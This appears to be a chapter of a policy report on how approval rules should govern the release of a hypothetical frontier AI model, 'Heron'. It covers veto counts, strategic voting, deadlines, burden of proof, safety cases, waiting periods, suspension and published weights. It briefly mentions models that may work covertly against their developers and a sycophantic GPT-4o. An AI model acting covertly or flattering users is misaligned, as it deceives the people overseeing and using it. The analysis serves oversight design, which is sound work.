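Heron's two reviewers will often read the same test report. Suppose they do so half the time, and always reach the same verdict when they do. The second veto then makes a difference only in the other half of cases. A safe model passes both reviewers with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. Per 1,000 models, the second veto prevents 8 bad releases instead of 16 and blocks about 40 more safe models instead of 81. Both the benefit and the harm are halved, so the break-even ratio is still about 5.

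Delay makes a second veto harder to justify, because a second review takes just as long when it adds nothing. Suppose the delay costs the developer, for every model, 5 per cent of what it would lose if a safe model were blocked. If the reviewers have independent evidence, the second veto is then worthwhile only when releasing an unsafe model is more than about 8 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, up from 5 times without the delay. If they share evidence half the time, the threshold rises to about 11 times. Money spent on separate tests, such as those an embedded evaluator could run, may therefore do more good than a second approval based on the same report.

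The order of reviews also affects delay. In the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz describe, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. This saves work, but every successful project has to wait for two reviews in turn. Members of a committee all review each project at the same time, which takes more work but less time. For Heron's developer, reviewing in sequence would save little work, because the second reviewer would still have to review the 830 of every 1,000 models that the first approves. Simultaneous reviews make sense unless the second review uses something scarce, such as a laboratory.

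The calculation also assumes that reviewers work equally hard no matter how many there are. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure can change its members' error rates. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check the model may look less closely. If two reviewers relaxed enough to approve 45 per cent of unsafe models each, both would approve about 20 per cent, the same share as one careful reviewer. Such slackness would be easier to spot if each reviewer recorded what they had tested before seeing the other's verdict.

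### Approving against one's own evidence

Reviewers may also vote against their own findings. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) makes this argument about juries that must be unanimous to convict. The same reasoning applies to reviewers who must all approve a release.

Suppose Heron needs approval from all five reviewers and one of them has found a problem. Her evidence alone raises the chance that Heron is unsafe from 10 per cent to 47. But any refusal blocks the release, so her vote matters only if the other four approve. She should therefore assume that those four found no problem, which lowers the chance that Heron is unsafe to about 0.2 per cent. She does better to approve unless a bad release would do more than about 460 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

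Her colleagues can reason the same way, and if they do, she learns less from their approvals. If a bad release does 50 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, then in equilibrium each reviewer who finds a problem approves anyway about one time in five.

| Rule and behaviour | Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve, and each follows her own evidence | 59% | 0.03% |
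| All five must approve, and they vote strategically | 66% | 0.57% |
| Four of five must approve, and each follows her own evidence | 92% | 0.67% |

When reviewers vote strategically, a unanimity rule approves about 18 times as many unsafe models as it would if they all followed their own evidence. Requiring four of five approvals is then nearly as safe as unanimity and blocks far fewer safe models. With this weighting of the two errors, the four-of-five rule also gives reviewers no reason to vote against their evidence, because a vote changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other four refuses. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows.

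People do behave this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six volunteers a jury-like decision. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' final decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

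Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries differ from the model in two ways. A jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial, not an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. He showed that either feature can make it rational for jurors to vote according to the evidence, and that unanimity can then outperform every other rule. In a release review, discussion lets a reviewer who found a problem compare findings with her colleagues instead of inferring what they saw from the fact that her vote matters. The closest equivalent to a mistrial is sending the package back for more tests. A refusal then has milder consequences, so a reviewer has less reason to suppress her doubts.

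Discussion helps only if people say what they know. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, point out that in Coughlan's model jurors share everything if they would all agree once they had seen all the evidence. If they are known to differ in how much evidence they need, no voting rule gets them to share everything.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen use an example of a three-person jury that is easy to apply to Heron. Two cautious reviewers will approve only if all three tests go well, while a bold one needs only one good result. The bold reviewer's test has gone badly. If she admits this, the cautious pair will refuse, but if she says it went well and their own tests did too, they will approve, which is what she wants. She risks nothing by lying, because she can still veto the deployment if her colleagues' results turn out to be bad as well.

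Under majority rule, the lie can backfire if she doesn't know how cautious her colleagues are. They may be as bold as she is, and both may have bad results. Her false report could then persuade them to approve a model that failed all three tests, and her single vote could not stop them. Uncertainty about other members' attitudes can therefore make honesty worthwhile under majority rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, for a wide class of cases, it never does so under unanimity. This result depends on the kind of evidence involved. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) changed the theoretical model so that pieces of evidence can be more or less consistent with one another. They found that members can then share everything they know, even if they might still disagree afterwards.

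A review by Heron's safety advisers alone is close to Coughlan's case, because the advisers meet, read each other's work, and probably want much the same thing. A joint decision by a product executive and a safety officer is closer to Austen-Smith and Feddersen's, because everyone knows that the executive needs less evidence to approve. But the jurors in both models can lie about what they saw without anyone finding out, whereas a test of Heron leaves logs. The developer can therefore require every approver to hand over all results, including failed and abandoned tests, before anyone votes. This makes a unanimity rule much less likely to distort the votes. A unanimous approval from people with known disagreements deserves some suspicion if they weren't required to share their results.

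### A veto on each risk or one total score

So far each reviewer has judged the whole model. A developer could instead give a biologist a veto over biological risk, a security specialist a veto over hacking, and so on. With five such specialists, each danger still gets only one expert check. Suppose Heron is unsafe only in biology. The biologist approves it with probability 0.2, and the other four, whose fields contain no danger, each approve with probability 0.9. Heron passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.13, compared with 0.04 if two biologists had each held a veto. The small protection the other four add comes entirely from false alarms, and false alarms by all five reviewers block 41 per cent of the models that are safe in every respect.

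Separate vetoes prevent strength in one area from hiding a failure in another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each use of an AI system, such as one task in a hospital. The system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. By default, it must reach a minimum on all five. For uses that affect human safety, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum. Policies could instead use a weighted total for low-risk administrative work, or put control and auditability ahead of the other scores for national security.

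Suppose Heron scores 95, 90, 88, 40 and 92, with the 40 for control because staff could not reliably shut it down. Its average is 81, so it would pass a test that required an average of 80 but fail one that required at least 70 on every score. The second test is better for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because good record-keeping does not make up for an unreliable off switch.

A minimum on each score has the opposite weakness. A model with 71 on all five would pass, while one with four scores of 99 and a single 69 would fail, though the first may be more dangerous overall. Moderate risks can add up, and they can also combine, as when a model that is fairly good at hacking is also fairly hard to monitor. An approver could require a minimum on each score to protect against a single severe failure, and a higher minimum on the average to protect against an accumulation of smaller ones.

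Both rules depend on the quality of the scores. Saparning's scheme is a blueprint, and its numbers can look more exact than the evidence behind them. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems with high scores, so the risk scale would have to run backwards, with 100 for the safest. An average also depends on weights, and whoever sets them can decide a close case. Heron's average of 81 would drop to 74 if control counted twice as much as each of the other scores. With separate minimums, the product team at least has to argue openly that 40 is good enough for control.

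### Deadlock

Tsebelis argued that the status quo becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and as their aims diverge. The divergence can matter more than the number. Suppose Heron's advisers demand a filter that stops at least 99 per cent of attacks, while an outside evaluator demands 97 and a regulator 95. If they care about nothing else, any filter that satisfies the advisers also satisfies the other two, so the extra vetoes change nothing. But if the evaluator insists on keeping records of every conversation and a privacy regulator forbids it, two approvers are enough to stop the release permanently. There may be a compromise that neither has thought of, and Choo and colleagues' method of searching for a mixture everyone accepts can help to find it.

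When reviewers deadlock, whatever is already in place stays. For a new model that means no release, which is a cautious outcome. But once Heron is on the market, the same rule can leave a known danger unfixed. If all five reviewers must agree to a stronger filter, one who thinks it is too expensive can keep the weak one in use. A rule that requires many approvals to expand access should therefore require fewer to tighten safeguards.

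Requiring unanimous approval favours caution when the decision is whether to release a model, but it also makes restrictions harder to adopt, which favours risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes this problem between states. It proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules on what the chips may compute. In the simplest version, a small group of major states must all sign any change to the rules. This protects each state from the others, but because the changes are often new restrictions, the state with the highest tolerance for risk effectively sets the limit for everyone.

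Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. If the states had not agreed on a replacement by then, every chip would lock, so a single state could threaten to withhold its agreement unless the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. This works less well in a small group, because if two of three states can extend the rules, the same two can refuse to and make demands of the third.

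An alternative is to let *k* of *n* votes change the rules. A state can then block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, it would need four. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes, since a hostile majority could otherwise write rules that slow down the chips one country relies on.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline ruleset would make *k*-of-*n* voting easier to accept. If the current rules expired without a replacement, the chips would revert to stricter rules built in from the start, which would always allow small-scale computing. A state that disliked a new set of rules could refuse it and continue under the baseline. They concede that the baseline would be technically difficult to build and that a major state would still not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

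The idea is easier to apply inside a company. Heron's approvers could agree beforehand that if they deadlock on a wider release, a limited group of staff may keep using the model without internet access. No approver could then threaten to stop all work to win a concession. The developer would have less reason to accept bad terms, and the approvers would have less reason to worry that a refusal would waste months of research. But this limited use has to be safe enough for everyone to accept for a long time, because anyone who prefers it to the proposed release has no reason to compromise.

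### When an override should be harder

An override is another way to break a deadlock, but it brings back some of the errors that the veto prevented. Suppose a safety officer with the same error rates as before reviews 1,000 models, and a five-member board may override her refusals. She refuses 170 models, of which 80 are unsafe. The board therefore sees a group in which 47 per cent of the models are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent of the original 1,000. More agreement should be required when a larger share of the models is unsafe, so an override should need a larger majority than an ordinary approval.

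If each director judges independently and is as accurate as the officer, a simple majority releases 89 of the 90 safe models she blocked and about 5 of the 80 unsafe ones. Requiring four of five directors still releases 83 of the safe models, but an unsafe one gets through only about once in every 2,000 models reviewed. Requiring four is better than a simple majority if a bad release does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, a condition that is easily met. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if it does more than about 58 times as much. The drawback of requiring four is that any two directors can uphold the officer's veto, so she needs to persuade only a minority.

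Requiring a larger majority no longer helps if the directors all rely on the same briefing. Suppose management briefs all five and they vote the same way as a result. They release 16 of the 80 unsafe models, as a single reviewer would, whether the rule requires three votes or five. A board that depends on management for its information therefore gains little from a higher threshold until it hears from the officer directly and can ask someone else to check her findings.

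Written reasons are more useful in that situation, because their value doesn't depend on how many people vote. They are also the only constraint when one person can override the decision, as OpenAI's chief executive can override the Safety Advisory Group. The reasons should state which finding the overrider rejects and on what evidence. An outsider can check a claim like "we think the attack on the filter needs equipment that few people have", but not "We considered all the risks". If the reasons would reveal how to defeat a safeguard, the developer could publish a summary and give the full version to the regulator.

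Publishing the reasons for an override before release gives outsiders time to object, and an executive who expects objections may think harder about whether the reasons will hold up. It also causes delay, and a company that has to defend every override in public might discourage its safety officer from refusing. A sensible compromise is to keep the reasons for small overrides on file for the board and publish them when the officer has refused because of a severe risk. An irreversible step, such as releasing model weights, should require both the larger majority and published reasons.

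None of this needs to apply when the board overrules an approval and holds a model back. That decision can also be wrong and expensive, but the directors can reverse it at their next meeting. If a simple majority can stop Heron but four of five directors must agree to release it over an objection, the stricter rule applies to the decision that is harder to undo.

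## Deadlines, burden of proof and withdrawal of approval

Approval rules need a default for when reviewers don't decide in time. A board that needs four of five directors to agree may fail to meet before Heron's planned release date, and a regulator may have too few testers to finish by then. The default can either let the developer release Heron unless someone objects by the deadline, or keep Heron unreleased until someone approves it. Both give the same result when every reviewer answers on time, so the choice matters most when reviewers are slow, overworked or undecided.

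American drug law has used both. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not show that the drug was dangerous, but she found the evidence of its safety thin. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had let the time run out, the company could have started selling it. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

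### When a late evaluation lets the model out

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law under which CAISI would test models but could not block them. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

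Suppose five developers each submit a model on the same day. CAISI has two teams, each team needs 30 days per model, and the deadline is 30 days.

| Rule when CAISI is late | Models evaluated before release | Models released without evaluation | Last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may release | 2 | 3 | Day 30 |
| One 30-day extension, then developer may release | 4 | 1 | Day 60 |
| No release until the evaluation is finished | 5 | 0 | Day 90 |

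With five teams, CAISI would finish every evaluation by day 30, and the three rules would give the same result. If it had only two teams, the choice of rule would determine whether the staff shortage leads to untested releases or to delays. In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's version weakens the check when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

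CAISI is far from having a team for every developer. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Even the larger sum might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology expects experts' salaries and secure computing facilities to cost more than running the tests, and notes that faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with the developers.

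The default also affects whether developers want CAISI to be well funded. If a late evaluation blocks a release, developers lose revenue whenever CAISI is short of staff, so they have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. They lose nothing if the release can go ahead anyway, and a developer that expects bad results might even submit its model in a busy month. The phrase "other constraints" could also cover delays the developer caused by handing over records late. A law could prevent this by pausing the deadline while CAISI waits for anything it has requested.

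The developer would still make the decision after an evaluation was finished. The institute's markup describes the arrangement as effectively a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement. A developer that ignored a warning would risk its reputation and might later have to pay damages. That may be enough for many harms, but neither disclosure nor damages would undo a catastrophe. The markup also acknowledges that the design is meant to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

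Anthropic's framework, which Amodei published the same month, would let the government block a model that fails its tests. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed starting with voluntary testing and making it compulsory later. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models to an industry-funded standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This order makes sense because requiring models to pass a test is useful only if the test is reliable. But the proposal sets no deadline for deciding whether the tests are good enough, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

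### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Companies later complained that the FDA was taking too long. Under a 1992 law, they began to pay fees that the agency used to hire reviewers, and in return it accepted target dates for its decisions. For most of the time since, it has aimed to decide standard applications within 10 or 12 months and urgent ones within six. If the FDA misses a date, the drug stays off the market, but Congress considers the agency's record on these targets when it renews the fees.

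Daniel Carpenter, whose later work on an FDA for AI is described above, studied the effect with Zucker and Avorn. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that the targets had led the FDA to concentrate approvals in the weeks just before the deadlines. The paper then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time.

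| Later event | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if companies withdrew 1 in 100 of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 5 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

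One explanation is that reviewers facing a deadline cut short the last stage of their work. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more safety problems anyway. The comparison group weakens this second explanation, because it included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, following even longer reviews. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that, after correcting them, they found no reliable link. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their figures and said the pattern still held. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had interfered with discussion late in the review.

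A deadline can be worth having even if it makes some decisions worse, so neither result proves that deadlines do more harm than good. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years.

AI reviewers would probably face the same deadline pressure, since officials whose superiors count late decisions have reason to finish on time whatever the product. But an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse the application, while a CAISI tester under OpenAI's blueprint could not. FDA reviewers also receive results from finished trials, whereas AI evaluators have to run many of their own tests before the deadline.

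Bad approvals would also be harder to notice for AI models than for medicines. A medicine may stay on sale for decades, long enough for researchers to count withdrawals, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Five frontier developers also produce too few models for a study like Carpenter's. Heron's board could at least record how many days each review took, which tests the reviewers dropped and whether approvals cluster at the deadline. If approvals do cluster there, the board should allow more extensions before it trusts the next one.

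### Burden of proof and the Challenger launch

When reviewers answer on time but the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the boosters' sections. No shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F (12°C), and the overnight forecast was well below freezing. But the engineers could not show that the seals would fail.

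NASA managers criticized the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that they had needed to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, whereas in an ordinary flight review they had to show that it was safe.

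The discussion that night concentrated on earlier flights with damaged seals. Some of these had launched in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Including the flights without damage, as the commission later did, would have given better evidence, and their records were available that night. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. If NASA had been required to prove that the launch was safe, it would have needed evidence that the seals worked in the cold, and it had none from any flight below 53°F.

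The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had grown used to damaged seals over several years, and that their culture favoured numbers over an engineer's judgement. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Both habits could affect an AI developer. Expert testers who found the sycophantic version of GPT-4o slightly off had no measurement to set against favourable user data.

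Suppose the reviewers put the chance that Heron exceeds the risk limit at 30 per cent. On that same evidence, the release fails if the developer must show that the chance is below 5 per cent, but goes ahead if objectors must show that it is above 90 per cent.

The burden of proof and the default outcome if a regulator doesn't act usually favor the same side, but a law can separate them. It could require a regulator's approval for every release while ordering the regulator to approve unless it can prove danger. That regulator could block Heron by staying silent but would have trouble defending a refusal in court. A law that forbids release before approval may therefore protect the public less than it seems to if it doesn't also require the developer to prove safety.

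The burden of proof on developers would be too high if approvers demanded certainty, because no developer could then release anything. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column on the secret federal framework, argues that few people expect anyone to certify an AI model as truly safe, because safety tests depend on knowledge from past mistakes. Developers should instead have to show that the remaining risk is below a stated limit for a stated use, which is the purpose of a safety case.

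### Safety cases as a condition of approval

In 2026 OpenAI accepted this burden of proof for training. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote on 14 September that the company already prepares safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to improve a model substantially. Two weeks later, OpenAI published guidelines proposing a similar requirement for every frontier developer.

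The guidelines would give OpenAI's safety staff more power over training than its Preparedness Framework gives them over release. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the run. The research leaders would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to write it carefully but could discourage them from admitting later that it was wrong.

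On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the principle beyond individual runs. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits. The burden of proof would mean little if developers also decided whether they had met it. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

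A safety case can miss serious dangers when the people writing it expect approval. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people involved assumed they were safe and treated the case as paperwork. BAE had left unresolved about 40 per cent of the hazards it listed. An outside adviser and the Ministry of Defence could both have questioned the work, but they let it through.

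Like BAE, an AI developer chooses which dangers the case covers and which tests it cites, and a reader who sees only the finished argument cannot tell what is missing. OpenAI also says that models may develop unexpected complexity at each new level of ability, so a case that was sound for Heron's predecessor may fail for Heron.

OpenAI intends its outside assessors to complement these cases. According to the announcements thezvi quotes, Apollo Research will check four separate claims about whether models work covertly against their developers, so it can reject one without judging the whole case. Approvers could go further and pay a second team to write the best possible case against release. The Nimrod's reviewers had only the case that the aircraft was safe.

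### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives reviewers time without requiring anyone's approval. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company may lengthen this period over time. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

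Fourteen days contain ten working days, half the time the European code of practice recommends giving evaluation teams with a model. The shortest of OpenAI's outside assessments with a published length lasts six weeks, so it would fit into a 60-day period but not into Anthropic's. Apollo's four months would not fit even into a 90-day period.

A wait of 14 or 90 days would set research back by less than its full length. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research compared with having no AI. Staff who worked without AI during a 14-day wait would do as much as they could have done in seven days with the model, so they would lose seven days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 45. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could still use earlier models. Amodei argues for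 even a short wait because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The two proposals may differ in length because of competition. A company that waits 90 days alone could fall most of a generation behind, whereas a legal requirement would delay its American rivals too. The proposals may also differ in scope. Diario TI describes the legal version as covering a much more capable model, so it might not apply to a minor update, and developers would have to agree on what counts as "much".

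A waiting period still allows release by default. On day 15 the model can be deployed, even if testers have found a problem, unless someone has the power to extend the wait. Anthropic's pretraining delay was different. The company promised to wait beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, so the delay ends when a condition is met, though Anthropic judges whether it has been. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, and adds that it had held back the full internal deployment of one.

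A legal waiting period would do more good if the developer had to send an evaluator the model and its test results on the first day. The evaluator could then extend the period once, in writing, after finding a specific danger.

### Expiry, suspension and appeal

Sexton proposes that any decision to block or release a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. A time limit on an approval means someone has to review Heron again. A time limit on a refusal is riskier, because the refusal could become a release by default when it expires. If a refusal lapses after 90 days, the developer should be entitled to a new decision rather than an automatic release.

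Expiring approvals could create more work than reviewers can handle. If five developers each have four models in use and renew each approval every six months, reviewers face 40 renewals a year. Even three teams that each complete 12 reviews a year would fall behind. American administrative law offers a partial solution. If a company applies for renewal in time, its existing licence generally stays valid until the agency decides. This rule would suit Heron's ordinary functions, but access to the version without the pathogen filter should lapse on its expiry date unless it has been renewed.

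*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models an approval that expires by design. People affected by an AI agent contribute credits for or against letting it run for another period. The mechanism adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 credits each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces 36, leaving net support of 64. If the agent passes, it receives a budget of computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

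The agent needs more net support to start than to continue. Suppose it needs 60 to start and 20 to continue, and starts with 64. In the next period, another opponent gives 4. Opposition rises to (6 + 2)² = 64 and net support falls to 36, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a third opponent also gives 4, opposition reaches 100, net support falls to zero and the agent stops. The gap prevents small changes of opinion from repeatedly switching the agent on and off, which would be hard on people who rely on it.

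Chandra and colleagues rightly exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme, because a popular model can still be dangerous. Their different standards for starting and continuing a deployment are useful for ordinary faults. For severe risks, approvers should apply the same risk limit at renewal as at first approval, because a dangerous model does not become safer when people come to depend on it.

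A successful attack on Heron's filter, a theft of its weights, or a new testing method that reveals abilities the first testers missed should bring a review forward. A rule that covers only new versions and new tools would miss these events, since the developer may have changed nothing. The safety case should list such triggers in advance, in specific terms. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a cautionary example from cybersecurity, where officials had still not settled which incidents count four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting critical incidents. "A public method that defeats the filter in more than 1 per cent of attempts" would be much easier to apply than "a serious safety event".

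An emergency suspension should require less evidence than a permanent withdrawal, because waiting for proof would leave users exposed while investigators work. If a day with a dangerous Heron in use does 20 times as much harm as a day without a safe one, approvers should suspend it once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own research. Help Net Security reports that when monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to ITHome, OpenAI's guidelines also say that a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Stopping by default does little harm because a false alarm wastes only some computing time.

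The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments, would work more slowly. Sexton explains that licensed private evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. That is a long time to allow when the risk is imminent. Sexton's larger objection is that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The government would therefore have to use its emergency power to make up for the lack of a required check.

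Stopping a model may not remove all its effects. If Heron has written training data for its successor or graded the successor's answers, the successor may have picked up the same fault. ITHome reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking such uses so that staff can undo them. A withdrawal notice for Heron should therefore also cover the models it helped train, at least until someone has checked them.

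Approvers should give written reasons whenever they suspend or restore a model. When the administration lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, it did not explain what had made the model safe, and Sexton asks whether the public can trust it after such a reversal. If officials had named the weakness and the test the repaired model had passed, other developers could have checked their own models for the same problem. If the details would help attackers, officials could publish the finding and keep the method secret.

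A developer should be able to appeal a suspension to someone who did not make the original decision. The suspension should remain in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model in use by appealing. In return, the appeal body should have to decide within days, and officials should have to justify the suspension again instead of making the developer prove it was wrong. Safety staff and outside evaluators should also be able to appeal a decision to restore the model.

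### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

All of these tools only work if someone can switch the model off, and nobody can do that once users have their own copies of Heron's weights. There will also be fewer reports of new dangers, because the developer cannot see what those users do. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents would have a gap for this reason. Chips that run only licensed models might eventually enforce an expiry date, but they would not stop copies running on ordinary chips.

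Sexton's "as far as possible" therefore excludes the decision where a second chance would be most valuable. Approvers should never allow a model's weights to be published by default, and they should ask the developer for more evidence than they would for a hosted model. The tests should include versions of Heron that skilled users have retrained to remove its refusals.

Hosted use would also help. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron has a dangerous flaw, and that six months of hosted use would have a 70 per cent chance of revealing it. If no such flaw is found in that time, the chance that Heron has one falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or about 3 per cent. Hosted use reveals less about dangers that appear only after someone removes the safeguards, so it cannot replace the tests on retrained versions.

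The inability to withdraw weights also has advantages. Fable 5's customers lost access for about 19 days, but no government could have taken a downloaded model away from them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access instead of technical barriers, according to TechCentral. Broad access lets independent researchers find faults that the developer missed, although they can't make every user install the repair. If models as capable as Heron are already free to download, keeping Heron's weights private prevents little extra harm. The developer should have to show that those models can do what Heron does, including the dangerous tasks.
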